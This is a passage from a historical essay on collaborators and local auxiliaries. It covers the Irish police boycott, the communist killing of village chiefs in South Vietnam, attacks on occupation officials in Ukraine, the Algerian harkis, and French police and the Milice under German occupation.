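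The police protected their men by withdrawing them. The historian W. J. Lowe, quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, writes that the police abandoned hundreds of rural posts from late 1919. This left large areas without any police. By January 1921 the county inspector in Cavan was complaining that republicans could act freely around the empty barracks.

Britain filled the gaps with its own war veterans. Most became ordinary constables, nicknamed the Black and Tans, while former officers joined a separate Auxiliary Division. Leeson writes that both groups were "fighting blind", because their intelligence was poor and guerrillas often surprised them. Combat experience in France did little to help them find people who hid among Irish farmers. The newcomers served alongside the remaining Irish constables, and the IRA complained in a memorandum that these men acted as "pointers", but the newcomers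 and the Irish constables often disliked each other.

Historians disagree about how much the campaign achieved. Lowe argues that it effectively destroyed the RIC without defeating it, while Donal O'Sullivan thinks the boycott succeeded less than its organisers claimed. Both may be partly right. Most of the old constables stayed on the payroll, but from a large barracks they could no longer see much of what happened in the villages. The men the British recruited to replace those who left lacked their local knowledge.

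### Village chiefs in South Vietnam

By 1958 the communists in South Vietnam were in serious trouble. President Ngo Dinh Diem's government had damaged their rural networks, and in one village the authorities had arrested all 20 party members. According to Whiteside, the communist leadership in the North refused to let the southerners begin open warfare but approved a campaign it called the "extermination of traitors".

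From 1959 the Vietnamese communist party's main targets were village chiefs and schoolteachers. The party wanted to stop officials interfering with its work in the villages, frighten its enemies and give its supporters confidence. Party officials vetted the killings and treated them as political acts. The party described this terror as selective, but its members also murdered the wives and children of some chiefs. Chinese communists openly criticised the Vietnamese for relying so much on terror.

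Once the chief was gone, the party replaced the village government with its own committees for security, recruitment, finance and propaganda. It also collected taxes, less for the money than because paying them meant recognising its authority. The Vietnamese campaign was therefore more ambitious than the Irish boycott of the police, which could leave the rest of a village's government working.

The government's intelligence suffered too. Kalyvas quotes the historian David Elliott, who found that the government could no longer protect its agents in the countryside. People who had informed for money decided it was not worth their lives, and revenge became much riskier for those who had informed out of spite.

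Whiteside credits the assassinations with giving the communists access to most of the rural population. They probably helped a great deal, but he doesn't separate the effect of the killings from that of the committees that followed, or from the anger over land that the party deliberately kept alive. If the party had killed chiefs without putting anything in their place, the government might have appointed new ones.

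### Officials in occupied Ukraine

Russia occupied parts of Ukraine in 2014 and much more in 2022, and it governs these areas through officials it has installed, some of them local. Both insurgents and Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, attack these officials. HUR claims many of the killings and sometimes credits local resistance members with helping. CNN's *Ukraine says it killed Kremlin-backed politician in car bombing in occupied Luhansk* (2023) reports the killing of Mikhail Filiponenko, a member of the Russian-backed assembly and a former separatist commander. HUR accused him of torturing prisoners, published his address, and warned other collaborators that it knew theirs. Such a warning is meant to convince collaborators that attackers choose their targets accurately, a belief Kalyvas considers essential to deterrence.

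The attacks have continued. Zadorozhnyy's *Explosion kills Russian occupation official in Berdiansk, Ukraine's intelligence claims* reports that Yevgeny Bogdanov, the deputy head of the city's occupation administration, was killed on 20 February 2025. He managed the administration's finances and coordinated the building of fortifications. A similar explosion had injured the city's Russian-installed head the previous December. UA.News' *Collaborator Vitaliy Plugataryov was eliminated in the occupied Kherson region*, citing the Russian-installed governor, describes a 2026 drone attack on Plugataryov, who had become head of a seized enterprise that May. Ynetnews' *Ex-Ukrainian submarine commander killed by hidden bomb in Crimea* reports that a bomb in Sevastopol killed Robert Shagaev, a Ukrainian submarine commander who had defected to Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014.

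These reports describe individual attacks, and several rely on a claim by one of the warring sides. They don't give a total for 2025 or 2026, or the number of officials at risk, so nobody can calculate q from them. They also don't show whether the killings make other officials resign. But the range of victims suggests that a civilian post offers little safety.

The rest of the inequality applies here in an unusual way. Ukraine had opened treason proceedings against Shagaev, so officials who expect Ukraine to return have to fear prison as well as revenge. Russia has annexed the territory and declared it permanently Russian, which makes leaving more embarrassing for Moscow and may reassure officials that r is low, provided they believe Russia can hold the territory.

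### Objections to killing collaborators

Under international humanitarian law, whether someone may be attacked depends on his role in the fighting, and collaboration alone is not a reason to kill him. In a war between states, opposing fighters may attack a local man who belongs to the occupier's armed forces, but they may attack a civilian official only while he takes a direct part in hostilities. Passing on a unit's position so that soldiers can attack it may count as direct participation, but collecting taxes or teaching does not. Police are normally civilians too, unless they belong to the armed forces or fight on their behalf. Once someone has surrendered, his captors may not kill him, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 prohibit executions without a proper trial. A government may make collaboration a crime and prosecute people for it, but this does not entitle it to assassinate them.

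These rules did not yet exist when insurgents targeted the Irish constables, and they leave some cases open to argument, such as a village guard who farms for most of the day or an official who organises the building of fortifications. They clearly forbid killing a chief's children.

The first moral objection is the number of innocent victims. Kalyvas cites an account of one commander in Algeria's National Liberation Front, or FLN, who had as many as 3,000 mainly innocent people executed in 1958 and 1959 after the French skilfully spread suspicion. Bad information is only part of the problem. If an innocent man's death frightens his neighbours as much as a guilty man's, so long as they believe he was guilty, the killers have little strategic reason to check. Kalyvas observes that in theory the best strategy would be to kill at random while appearing to target the guilty.

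Many collaborators also have little choice. Children of Irish policemen recalled that their fathers had families to feed and no other trade. When masked men in County Limerick told a woman to stop working at a police barracks, she answered that she had six children and no other income, and they left her unharmed.

Insurgents have defended attacks on local collaborators in several ways. In a proclamation he drafted in February 1919, Séamus Robinson, an IRA man in Tipperary, argued that the courts had convicted Irish political prisoners on policemen's evidence. He considered the police paid spies who endangered every citizen. Republicans could add that they had told policemen to resign. An insurgency also has no safe prisons or courts, and waiting for proof can be fatal. An Italian partisan quoted by Kalyvas asked how his side could wait for proof of betrayal when that proof might be a comrade's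 arrest or death.

That dilemma is real, but insurgents have used it to justify far more than it can. At most, it justifies killing someone who is about to expose others and whom the insurgents cannot stop in any other way, but not a schoolteacher or a man who resigned last year. Some Irish republicans preferred ostracism. Séamus Bourke, a Sinn Féin member of parliament, told an audience in 1919 to make policemen's lives unbearable rather than shoot them, although a month earlier he had said that anyone who did shoot one could have an easy conscience. Ostracism spares lives, but Hughes doubts that the Irish boycott could have worked without the shootings that accompanied it.

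## What did the harkis do for France, and what happened to them?

Being abandoned by France was far deadlier for the harkis than serving it. The FLN began its revolt against French rule on 1 November 1954. By 1962, between 200,000 and 250,000 Algerians had served France as auxiliaries at some point, according to Moumen's *Les harkis (1954-2022). Histoire, mémoires et pardon* (2022). Only about a tenth of them reached France after the war.

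### Five kinds of auxiliary

In France "harki" has come to mean almost any Algerian Muslim who sided with the French, and in Algeria it means a traitor. During the war it meant only a member of a harka, a unit that the French army raised for operations near its members' homes. In *Les supplétifs Algériens dans l'armée française pendant la guerre d'Algérie*, Ageron (1995) used French army archives to describe five kinds of auxiliary, including the harkis. The table gives Ageron's figures for the daily pay of the lowest rank, in old francs. The strengths are Moumen's figures for February 1961, except in the last row, which gives Ageron's figure for the end of that year.

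| Auxiliaries | Main work | Terms | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harkis, from 1955 | Patrols, sweeps, scouting and guard duty alongside regular units | Day labour at 750 francs, with no contract until late 1961 | 57,000 |
| Mokhaznis, from 1955 | Guarding the rural posts where French officers ran local administration | Six-month contracts, from 820 francs | 19,450 |
| Mobile security groups, from 1955 | Policing the countryside, markets and roads | Contracts, uniforms and barracks, from 1,020 francs | 9,100 |
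| Self-defence groups, from 1956 | Guarding their own villages and reporting guerrillas | Mostly unpaid | 65,850, of whom 29,270 had weapons |
| Territorial and reserve units, from 1956 | Escorting convoys and guarding work sites | European reservists, with some Muslims from 1958 and full-time Muslim guards from 1960 | About 4,000 Muslims |

The harkis did more of the fighting than France's other auxiliaries and served on the worst terms. *L'engagement des harkis (1954-1962)* (Hautreux, 2006) gives the same basic rate of 750 francs for harkis, mokhaznis and mobile security groups, but only the harkis went without free lodging, family allowances and social insurance. The army treated a harki's wound as an accident at work. In September 1961 the commander in Algeria was still reminding officers that a harki was a day labourer and that they should tell him so if his work slackened.

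The French had a political reason for keeping the harkis in this position. In 1957 the civilian government in Algiers proposed turning the harkas into an "Algerian counter-guerrilla formation" with its own ranks. General Raoul Salan, then commander-in-chief, angrily refused because he thought this would lay the foundations of an Algerian army and so concede that there was an Algerian nation.

Officers also distrusted the harkis' loyalty. In 1957 the army issued each harki a hunting gun and 25 cartridges. Better rifles followed, but in 1959 an army magazine advised officers to lock up or chain the weapons and keep Europeans in the guard posts. In 1960 a battalion commander reported his harkis' complaint that the army disarmed them after each operation and left them unprotected in the village, while the French soldiers double-locked themselves into their post.

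### How the force grew

The number of harkis grew from 2,186 in January 1957 to over 10,000 that September, about 28,000 at the start of 1959, and about 60,000 in 1960. Chemins de mémoire's *The harkis, from Algeria to France* gives 63,000 for January 1961, slightly more than Ageron's tables show. Including the other auxiliaries, France then had roughly 120,000 armed Algerians outside its regular army.

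France recruited harkis partly because it was short of troops. The army was trying to hold posts all over Algeria, and it expected fewer conscripts from 1957 because of the low birth rate during the Second World War. Its officers had also concluded from the war in Indochina that local men made the best counter-guerrilla troops. But Hautreux thinks propaganda mattered most. The high command wanted to show the world that Algerian Muslims were fighting for France, and it hoped each harki would bring his relatives and friends over to the French side.

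General Maurice Challe, who took command at the end of 1958, wanted to organise the auxiliaries into a "party of France" to oppose the independence movement. President Charles de Gaulle disliked sending harkis against other Algerians, so Challe obtained another 30,000 by promising him that they would only do guard duty. Challe broke that promise, and the party never came into being.

The political purpose also affected the statistics. De Gaulle announced in November 1959 that 180,000 Muslims were fighting on France's side, a figure he got from the staff in Algiers. Ageron found that the personnel office's detailed returns, for regulars and armed auxiliaries together, added up to only 118,000. In December 1961, staff officers discussed the need to show 45,000 harkis instead of 40,000 to justify their budget. All the totals above therefore have a fair margin of error.

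### Why men joined

Ageron concludes from the officers' reports that only a small minority, many of them army veterans, joined out of French patriotism. Most were poor men without work. A harki could earn 25,000 francs a month, enough to support a family, while a French second lieutenant earned no more than 75,000. In 1960 some harkis said, "We are workers and nothing more," and refused even to report guerrillas they had seen.

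The army had made some of this poverty worse by clearing whole areas and moving their inhabitants into resettlement villages, away from their fields and grazing. Chemins de mémoire's *The harkis' Algerian War* suggests that the auxiliaries' pay was partly a form of aid to a rural society that these removals had damaged. A man who enlisted because he could no longer farm still made a choice, but he made it after the French army had taken away his main alternative.

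Others had less choice. Some captured guerrillas joined the French forces under threat of death, and the police or army blackmailed suspects, including boys of 13, into joining. According to Moumen, soldiers sometimes drove a man through his village in a military vehicle so that the guerrillas would think he had already changed sides.

The FLN also drove people to the French. Its fighters killed minor notables and low-ranking officials, sometimes for no reason their neighbours could see, and the victims' relatives wanted revenge or protection. French police intelligence believed that most recruits to the mobile groups were men whom the guerrillas had wronged. Family rivalries also drove men to the French side. The first harkas, in the Aurès mountains in 1955, drew on the Touaba clan, which still supplied about a third of the harkis in that area later in the war. In the Ouarsenis mountains,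 the Beni Boudouane followed a local notable, the bachaga Boualem, whose harka of about 1,500 men was only partly under French control.

Ageron considers it pointless to weigh these motives against one another, and many men must have had several at once. Still, the mix of motives affected how far France could rely on them. A day labourer has reason to leave if the pay stops or the work becomes too dangerous, but a man whose brother the FLN has killed may have nowhere else to go.

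### Good units and bad ones

The army had no common system for training harkas, so their quality depended heavily on the officer in charge and on how he had recruited his men. Harkas that grew out of a clan with its own reasons to oppose the FLN had some cohesion from the start, but mass recruitment in 1957 largely ended the practice of forming them this way. General Gaston Parlange, who had backed the first harkas in the Aurès, wanted to form them only where local conditions were suitable, but the high command wanted them in every sector. Colonel Georges Buis thought only three or four of the 30 or so harkas under him were loyal.

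Close leadership seems to have helped prevent desertion. The gendarmerie's hunting commandos, light units that tracked guerrilla bands, had far more non-commissioned officers than ordinary harkas and recorded only three desertions between December 1959 and February 1961. But these were picked units, so leadership may not explain all of the difference. Units that fought aggressively could still contain disloyal men. The Commando Georges was famous for its former guerrillas, but in March 1960 the French discovered that some of them were passing weapons and uniforms to the FLN.

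The worst failures came from groups that kept their own leaders, since a leader who brought France a whole force at once could also take it away. In 1957 France armed 1,400 men under Djilali Belhadj, known as Kobus, who posed as nationalist guerrillas while fighting the FLN. When his men worked out what he was doing, they killed him and nearly all went over to the FLN. Mohammed Bellounis, a nationalist rival of the FLN, had about 3,500 men on the French payroll until he turned against France in June 1958. The French killed him the following month, recruited 248 of his men as harkis, and had to fight more than a thousand of the others.

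The self-defence groups did little harm to either side. The French staff credited them with killing ten guerrillas in a year when the groups had nearly 25,000 weapons. Some villagers told the French openly that they had accepted the guns out of fear and would not use them against the guerrillas.

### How the FLN dealt with them

The FLN's army, the ALN, treated different kinds of auxiliaries differently. Captured ALN reports describe the mobile groups as mercenaries who were often crueller than French soldiers, and the harkis as men the French had coerced and then compromised. In its intelligence files, the ALN distinguished harkis who had joined under duress and "remained patriots" from those who were too zealous. The distinction made sense because a reluctant harki was more useful to the guerrillas alive and in French service.

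Many harkis helped the FLN. French military security believed that most harkas had been paying dues to the FLN since 1958 or 1959, and that some men had enlisted on its orders to obtain weapons and information. In 1961 military security investigated 322 cases of collusion involving 1,014 auxiliaries and Muslim soldiers. Captured guerrillas said some harkis pretended not to see them during operations or warned them about French ambushes. The French placed paid informers in the harkas, who were supposed to kill suspected FLN members if necessary.

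The FLN also invited harkis to change sides. Its provisional government voted an amnesty for "patriotic" harkis in December 1958, and in 1959 the ALN sent out certificates of pardon that could serve as safe-conducts. The FLN began making threats in late 1959, then renewed its appeals to brotherhood in 1960. In later leaflets, it urged harkis to come over before it was too late. Most harkis could not read the leaflets, but they heard about the offers and tried to keep on good terms with both sides. They told the ALN that the French had forced them into uniform, and told the French that they had served well and harmed nobody.

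By 1961, civilians were throwing stones at harkis and attacking some of them with knives in cafés, and children were telling them they were "marked" while drawing a finger across the throat. This was frightening even though the FLN did not kill very many harkis. French records show that about 1,158 were killed in fighting or attacks between April 1959 and March 1962, out of an average strength of 50,000, or roughly 0.8% a year.

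### Did the harkis desert?

The army's personnel office counted 430 desertions by auxiliaries of all kinds in 1960, from a force of about 120,000, and 724 in 1961. Both years' rates were below 1%. Algerians in the regular army, many of them conscripts, deserted at a considerably higher rate.

These figures make the auxiliaries look more loyal than they were. Hautreux questions what desertion means for men who mostly had no contract and could leave on any day. The army did not count men who resigned as deserters, and it dismissed suspects before they could desert. Nor did it count harkis who stayed on the payroll while paying the FLN. The low rate shows that few men openly broke with France, but it is weak evidence of how many wanted France to win.

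Even so, it is fairly clear that the auxiliaries did not collapse before France decided to leave. De Gaulle offered Algerians self-determination in September 1959, and formal peace talks opened at Évian on 20 May 1961. Up to that point the number of harkis had held at around 60,000. Desertions then rose, and more men threatened to resign. The French also began to shrink the force, dissolving harkas and taking rifles back from self-defence groups they no longer trusted. The number of villages with such a group fell from 2,065 at the end of 1960 to 1,140 a year later. In March 1962, on the eve of the ceasefire, there were still about 41,000 harkis. Auxiliaries deserted in large numbers only in the first three months of 1962, when the personnel office counted 865 desertions, more than in the whole of 1961.

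Historians still argue about why de Gaulle gave up Algeria, but their explanations concern French domestic politics and France's position in the world much more than the state of its auxiliaries. The harkis collapsed because France decided to leave, and the FLN did not have to break them first to win.

### From ceasefire to reprisals

On 8 March 1962 the armed forces minister, Pierre Messmer, sent commanders a note about what to do with Muslims in French service. It offered harkis a six-month contract under army protection, during which officers were to explain how hard it would be to settle in France. Messmer wanted few of them to settle there, but he added that officers could not refuse a man who was clearly in danger.

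France and the FLN signed the Évian Accords on 18 March, and the ceasefire began the next day. The accords contained guarantees against reprisals. A decree of 20 March then let harkis enlist in the regular army, take the six-month contract, or go home with a bonus. Of the 28,395 men the army asked, 23,415 took the bonus, 3,233 took the contract and 1,747 enlisted.

Ageron takes this as evidence that most harkis had never thought of themselves as French soldiers. That may be right, but the harkis had less choice than this suggests. Hautreux points out that former harkis living in France rarely mention the three options, and that local commanders often seem to have simply dismissed their men. FLN agents, who could now move about openly, were promising pardon to those who stayed in Algeria, sometimes in return for the bonus. By 1 May only 11,998 harkis were still serving. Hautreux calculates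 that of those who had left since 1 March, 80% had taken the bonus and 3.5% had deserted.

The French army disarmed its auxiliaries as it discharged them, sometimes tricking them because it feared a mutiny. Those who asked to go to France had to complete an application, which was difficult for men who seldom read French. Officials checked whether each applicant was really under threat and whether he was physically and morally fit to settle in France. The fitness requirement tended to exclude old men.

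Some officers ignored the procedure and smuggled their men out. On 12 May Louis Joxe, the minister for Algerian affairs, ordered a search for those responsible and told the authorities to send back auxiliaries who arrived outside the official plan. He asked them to keep the order quiet. The government said it feared that the OAS, a terrorist organisation of settlers and soldiers opposed to independence, would recruit the harkis. The fear had some basis, since the OAS was killing people in both countries in the spring of 1962, but Moumen calls the danger illusory, and the policy applied to families as well as fighters. By the end of June France had taken in about 10,000 people.

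The ALN had told its fighters to leave the harkis alone for the time being. It promised in leaflets to forgive past faults, but a regional circular of 10 April already stated that traitors would face final judgment once Algeria was independent. The FLN's promise of pardon was therefore no more reliable than France's promise of protection.

Independence came in early July, and large-scale killing began that month. It continued until September, resumed in October and gradually declined in 1963. No single policy directed the killing. The FLN's leaders were fighting one another for power, and regional commanders did as they liked. Ageron (2000), in *Le « drame des Harkis »*, quotes some officers who called for punishment and others who told people to wait until the French army had gone. In some places popular tribunals sentenced former auxiliaries to death or forced labour. In others crowds killed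 them without trial, and neighbours took the chance to settle old quarrels. The victims included elected officials, civil servants and the FLN's nationalist rivals. The new authorities also made thousands of prisoners clear mines from the frontier barriers.

French troops stayed in Algeria until 1964. They sheltered people who reached their bases, but in August 1962 their commander forbade them to search the villages for former harkis, though some units did so anyway. In September the prime minister, Georges Pompidou, ordered that families who had taken refuge with the army be moved to France. Hautreux estimates that 60,000 to 80,000 Muslims, including wives and children, eventually reached France, about half of them without official help. In June 1963 Algeria's leader, Ahmed Ben Bella, declared that the country had pardoned the harkis, and he threatened to execute people who went on killing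 them.

### How many died

Nobody knows how many people died in the reprisals. Estimates range from 10,000 to 150,000, and the origins of both figures can be traced.

The lower figure comes from Jean Lacouture, a journalist at *Le Monde*, who reported in November 1962 that more than 10,000 harkis had died since the ceasefire. A friend on the military staff had given him the number in confidence. It was well above the army's informal estimates, but it is probably better read as a minimum, because it covered only the period to 1 November and the French commander had admitted in October that he knew almost nothing about what was happening in much of the country.

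The higher estimate started with a single district. The former sub-prefect of Akbou, in Kabylia, reported in 1963 that at least 750 people, and probably about 1,000, had died there. He assumed that each of Algeria's 72 districts had lost 1,000 to 1,500, which gives 72,000 to 108,000. Elsewhere in his report, he mentioned that people often quoted figures of up to 2,000 for other districts. A veterans' association multiplied 2,000 by 72 and rounded the result up to 150,000.

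The multiplication assumes the whole country suffered as badly as Akbou or worse, but Akbou is in the Soummam valley, one of the areas where French intelligence reported the most killings. About a third of the dead in the sub-prefect's account were civilians, not auxiliaries. The result also exceeds the largest number of armed auxiliaries France ever had at one time. Hautreux says the figure has no rational basis.

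Several estimates in between have similar problems. One support committee scaled up a partial count to reach 25,000 to 30,000, and an association of former officers doubled that to about 60,000. The association's founder later admitted it had lacked information. The abstract of *L'histoire des Harkis* (2001) gives 60,000 to 80,000, and General Maurice Faivre, who wrote several books on the subject, estimated 55,000 to 75,000. The historian Benjamin Stora suggests 10,000 to 25,000. Moumen thinks a better estimate is possible, but only by comparing French and Algerian archives with testimony, region by region.

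A French police note of March 1962 put the number of auxiliaries killed in the entire war at 2,500. Even the lowest estimate of deaths in the months after the war, 10,000, is four times that number. The ratio is somewhat lower if the civilians among those victims are excluded.

### Recognition in France

Those who escaped to France were not welcome. Under an order of July 1962, they lost their French nationality unless they declared, on French soil, that they wished to keep it. About 42,000 people passed through camps such as Rivesaltes, where families spent the first winter partly in tents and many infants died. Most left within months. Officials considered some impossible to resettle and sent them to the camps at Bias and Saint-Maurice-l'Ardoise, which stayed open until the residents revolted in 1975.

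France held its first national day of tribute to the harkis in 2001. In 2016 President François Hollande acknowledged the responsibility of French governments for abandoning them, the massacres of those left behind and the conditions in the camps. Emmanuel Macron asked their forgiveness in September 2021. A law of February 2022 recognised France's responsibility for the living conditions in the camps and forest villages where it had placed many of the families. It offered compensation to people who had lived there up to 1975, but none for the failure to evacuate men from Algeria.

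The European Court of Human Rights made much the same distinction in April 2024, in *Tamazount and Others v. France*. It ruled that the treatment of harkis' children in the Bias camp had violated their rights, and that France had paid them too little compensation. But it accepted the French courts' refusal to judge the 1962 decision not to bring the harkis to safety, which those courts had considered part of the conduct of foreign relations.

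## How much of the German occupation of France rested on French police and militia?

Germany found a working police force in France in 1940 and left most of it in place, so it did not have to raise a large force of day labourers, as the French later did in Algeria. The Vichy government, under Marshal Philippe Pétain, ran the police in both the occupied zone and the free zone, though the Germans could also give them orders in the occupied zone. Policemen who had served the Republic kept their jobs, local contacts and files. The Milice was formed almost three years later and was always much smaller.

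### German and French numbers

Counting every German soldier in France would overstate the force Germany had to police it. Nearly 60 German divisions were in France and the Low Countries in June 1944, but they were there mainly to fight an Allied landing, and some were recovering from the war in the Soviet Union. According to Chemins de mémoire's *The services of German repression in Occupied France*, only about 21,000 German officials and police were assigned specifically to keep order in March 1942, and the military command often complained of staff shortages. The other German figures in the table come from the same source, and the Milice figures come from Vandenhelsken (2020), in *Miliciens et miliciennes en sortie de guerre*.

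| Force | Date | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| German military police (Feldgendarmerie) | End of 1941 | 6,000 |
| All German officials and police for keeping order | March 1942 | About 21,000 |
| Sipo-SD, the German security police and Nazi party security service | 1942–44 | Never more than 3,000 |
| French police and gendarmes | 1942 | Roughly 100,000 |
| Milice, active members | 1943–44 | At most 15,000 |
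| Franc-garde, the Milice's armed branch | June 1944 | About 5,000 |

The figure of 100,000 French police is rough. It combines the city police with the gendarmes, who policed the countryside, and the mobile reserve groups, military-style units that Vichy created in 1941. About 30,000 of these men worked in and around Paris. France had some 40 million inhabitants, so the national total came to 2.5 police per 1,000, slightly more than Quinlivan's 2.3 for ordinary American policing. Reaching 20 per 1,000 would have taken 800,000. Germany could manage with far fewer partly because most French people were not fighting it in 1942.

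The Germans were especially short of detectives. The army's Secret Field Police, which led the main investigations of the Resistance, had twenty groups of about 100 people each. At most 45 in each group were police officers, and the rest included typists, orderlies and drivers. That left at most 900 officers for an occupied zone covering three-fifths of the country.

These figures show how much labour Germany saved by using the French police, but they don't show that Germany would have lost France without the police. When the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, Germany occupied the free zone within days. In Poland, it ruled without a collaborating government and relied much more on terror. Ruling France that way would have taken men Germany wanted for the war against the Soviet Union.

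### The bargain between Bousquet and Oberg

In March 1942, Hitler moved responsibility for repression in France from the army to the Sipo-SD, under Carl Oberg, a general in the SS, the Nazi party's armed wing. Oberg had wide powers but few men. In April, René Bousquet, a young prefect, became head of Vichy's police. Bousquet had plenty of men, but the Germans often gave direct orders to those in the occupied zone, and he wanted to bring those men back under French command.

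The two men negotiated over the summer, and Oberg announced the result on 8 August. The French police would act against communists, saboteurs and other enemies of Germany, and would share information. In return, the Germans would leave the police under French command and stop making them choose hostages for execution. French courts would try most of the people French police arrested, but not those who had attacked Germans. Oberg had not promised to stop shooting hostages, and within days German firing squads shot nearly 90 of them outside Paris.

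Bousquet could present the agreement as a defence of French sovereignty. But he would keep his autonomy only while the Germans were satisfied with the results, so he had a reason to order arrests he might otherwise have left to them. Oberg could reward Bousquet with something he valued while Germany gave up very little.

French police were already carrying out the bargain before Oberg announced it. On 2 July Bousquet agreed that they would arrest foreign and stateless Jews. On 16 and 17 July, about 4,500 French policemen arrested some 13,000 Jews in Paris and its suburbs, more than 4,000 of them children. They held many of the families for days in the Vélodrome d'Hiver, an indoor cycling track, with hardly any food or water. Germany later deported nearly all the prisoners to Auschwitz. Pierre Laval, who led Vichy's government, had suggested including children under 16, whom the Germans had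 not yet asked for.

The French police used more men in this one operation than the Sipo-SD ever had in all of France. They also knew where to go, because the Paris police had compiled a card index from a census of Jews that the Germans had ordered in 1940. From the cards, they identified more than 27,000 people to arrest. Roughly half escaped, some because policemen had warned them. In August, Vichy's police also rounded up foreign Jews in the free zone, where Germany had no occupying troops. Vichy handed over about 10,000 people from that zone in 1942.

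Vichy did not always obey the Germans. According to a review of historian Simon Kitson's book in Reviews in History, French counter-intelligence arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942, and several dozen of them faced execution. Vichy's wish to be the only authority policing French soil could explain both these arrests and Bousquet's bargain.

After 1942 Germany could rely less on French policemen. Several bishops had protested against the round-ups, and Germany was starting to lose the war. In February 1943 Vichy also introduced compulsory labour service in Germany, so policemen and gendarmes had to hunt for neighbours' sons who evaded it. Deportations of Jews fell from about 42,000 in 1942 to about 17,000 in 1943. Police reluctance only partly explains the fall, because many Jews had gone into hiding or fled to the south-east, where the Italian occupiers protected them until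 September 1943. Still, the reluctance mattered because Oberg did not have enough men to make the arrests without the French police.

### From the state police to the Milice

Joseph Darnand was meanwhile gathering volunteers who needed less persuading. A decorated veteran of the First World War, he led the Alpes-Maritimes branch of Vichy's veterans' legion. He founded the Service d'ordre légionnaire there in August 1941, and it later spread across the country. On 30 January 1943 Vichy turned it into the Milice. Laval was the official head, but Darnand ran it. The Milice described itself as an association of French people committed to their country's recovery, while the lyrics of its anthem were hostile to communists, Freemasons and Jews.

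EHRI's *French Militia* describes the Milice as a paramilitary force of 30,000 soldiers, and other accounts give 25,000 to 30,000. These figures are better read as counts of people who enrolled, many of whom did little or soon left. Vandenhelsken gives no more than 15,000 active members across both zones. Only the franc-garde, made up of men aged 18 to 45, was a military force. It had 5,000 members in June 1944, a sixth of EHRI's figure. The wider Milice also had women members and a youth branch.

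Many but not all members shared Darnand's politics. According to HistoryNet, the Milice attracted antisemites, fascists and opponents of capitalism, along with criminals and a sizeable number of young men avoiding compulsory labour in Germany. The labour draft therefore drove men into both the Milice and the maquis, the Resistance bands that hid in the hills and forests.

At first, most miliciens had no weapons. The Resistance began killing them in the spring of 1943, and Laval would not give Darnand the arms he asked for. Darnand turned to the SS, which made him an officer that August, and the Germans started to arm his men. The killings probably pushed the Milice closer to Germany, although Darnand was already moving that way because of his beliefs.

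Darnand took charge of all French police forces in early January 1944, when Pétain had lost the Germans' confidence and they expected an Allied landing. Chemins de mémoire's *Selbstschutzpolizei* reports that miliciens received several key posts in the repressive apparatus. The Milice could now operate in the north as well as the south, and on 20 January Vichy created courts martial that sentenced captured resisters to death with almost no hearing.

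Even then, the Germans wanted another force under their own command. They planned to train 150 members of collaborationist parties for Paris and groups of 50 for the regions. By May 1944, they had sent teams of only about fifteen men, each led by a German officer, to four regions. The team in Rennes arrested about 60 people resisting forced labour soon after it arrived, so even a small unit could do serious harm. But some parties had no suitable candidates to send, and a German police officer rated the recruits' quality as moderate.

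When Germany turned from Bousquet's police to the political volunteers, it got men who were less likely to change sides, but far fewer of them. A Breton party activist or a shopkeeper's son in the franc-garde could not replace a gendarme who had spent years in the same villages, so Darnand still needed the old police.

The fighting at Glières, an Alpine plateau near Annecy, showed the limits of both forces. About 450 maquisards gathered there in early 1944 to collect weapons parachuted in by the British. Gendarmes, mobile reserve groups and miliciens sealed off the plateau. Some of the police were unenthusiastic, and the maquis leader, Lieutenant Tom Morel, tried to reach local agreements with them. On the night of 9 March, he raided a mobile reserve group that he accused of breaking a promise to free a prisoner, and the group's commander shot him dead.

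The Milice attacked the plateau on 20 March and failed. Germany then brought in several thousand troops, with artillery and aircraft, and attacked on 26 March. The maquis commander ordered his men to withdraw that night. The Germans needed French help less for the assault than for the hunt that followed, when French police and miliciens helped guard the routes down and search for those who had escaped. More than 100 maquisards died, most of them during the hunt or by execution afterwards.

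### How the Resistance treated policemen and miliciens

The Resistance tried to recruit policemen because a friendly one could warn a family before a raid, lose a file or supply blank identity papers. From 1942 it had a network for infiltrating the civil service, including the police, and three resistance groups formed inside the Paris force. Underground newspapers and the BBC's French broadcasts warned policemen that France would punish the zealous ones after the war. These warnings gave less zealous policemen a reason to work slowly, much as the FLN's offers of pardon did for harkis who wanted to keep on good terms with both sides.

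Miliciens had much less to offer the Resistance, and they had chosen to join the Milice. Resisters attacked them at home and in the street. They also killed some policemen who hunted communists or tortured prisoners. But policemen could usually improve their chances of being spared by doing their jobs badly, whereas the Resistance treated membership in the Milice as an offence in itself.

The Resistance probably got more warnings and suffered fewer arrests by courting the police than it would have by shooting them indiscriminately. It is hard to tell how much difference this made, because policemen also became friendlier to the Resistance as a German defeat became more likely. A policeman who expected to answer to a new government had good reason to find a resister who would vouch for him, even if no one had tried to recruit him.

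The most prominent milicien the Resistance killed was Philippe Henriot, Vichy's secretary of state for information and propaganda since January 1944. His radio talks attracted large audiences, even among people who disliked him. On 28 June 1944, resisters posing as miliciens talked their way into his ministry in Paris and shot him. His death deprived Vichy of its best speaker less than two months before the liberation of Paris. Miliciens took revenge on prisoners who had no part in the killing. On 29 June Paul Touvier, a Milice officer, had seven Jewish prisoners shot near Lyon, and on 7 July miliciens murdered Georges Mandel, a Jewish former interior minister.

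### Did Vichy's rule reduce resistance?

The demarcation line between the two zones seemed to offer a way to measure what Germany gained by letting French people govern. In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, Ferwerda and Miller (2014) used a regression discontinuity design to compare municipalities close to the line in the departments of Charente, Cher, Saône-et-Loire and Vienne. They argued that the line's exact route was arbitrary, so municipalities just on either side of it should have been much alike, apart from who governed them. They left out municipalities that the line cut through, and repeated the comparison for strips from 10 to 25 kilometres wide on each side.

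"Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule" found significantly less resistance where Vichy governed. It argues that a share in government won over some French groups. Groups with authority under Vichy were less likely to resist, and violence was greater in regions dominated by groups that Vichy excluded.

Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, objected that the demarcation line followed the railways. Days before the armistice talks, Hitler discussed the future zones with his generals, and General Alfred Jodl drew the boundary to keep two important routes in German hands. One crossed central France from Belfort to Nantes, and the other ran from Tours through Bordeaux to the Spanish border. Near the boundary, the German side therefore had 2.5 to 4 times as much multi-track railway as the other side, and saboteurs often attacked these main lines. In the four departments,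 78% of the sabotage took place in the 17% of municipalities that had a double-track railway.

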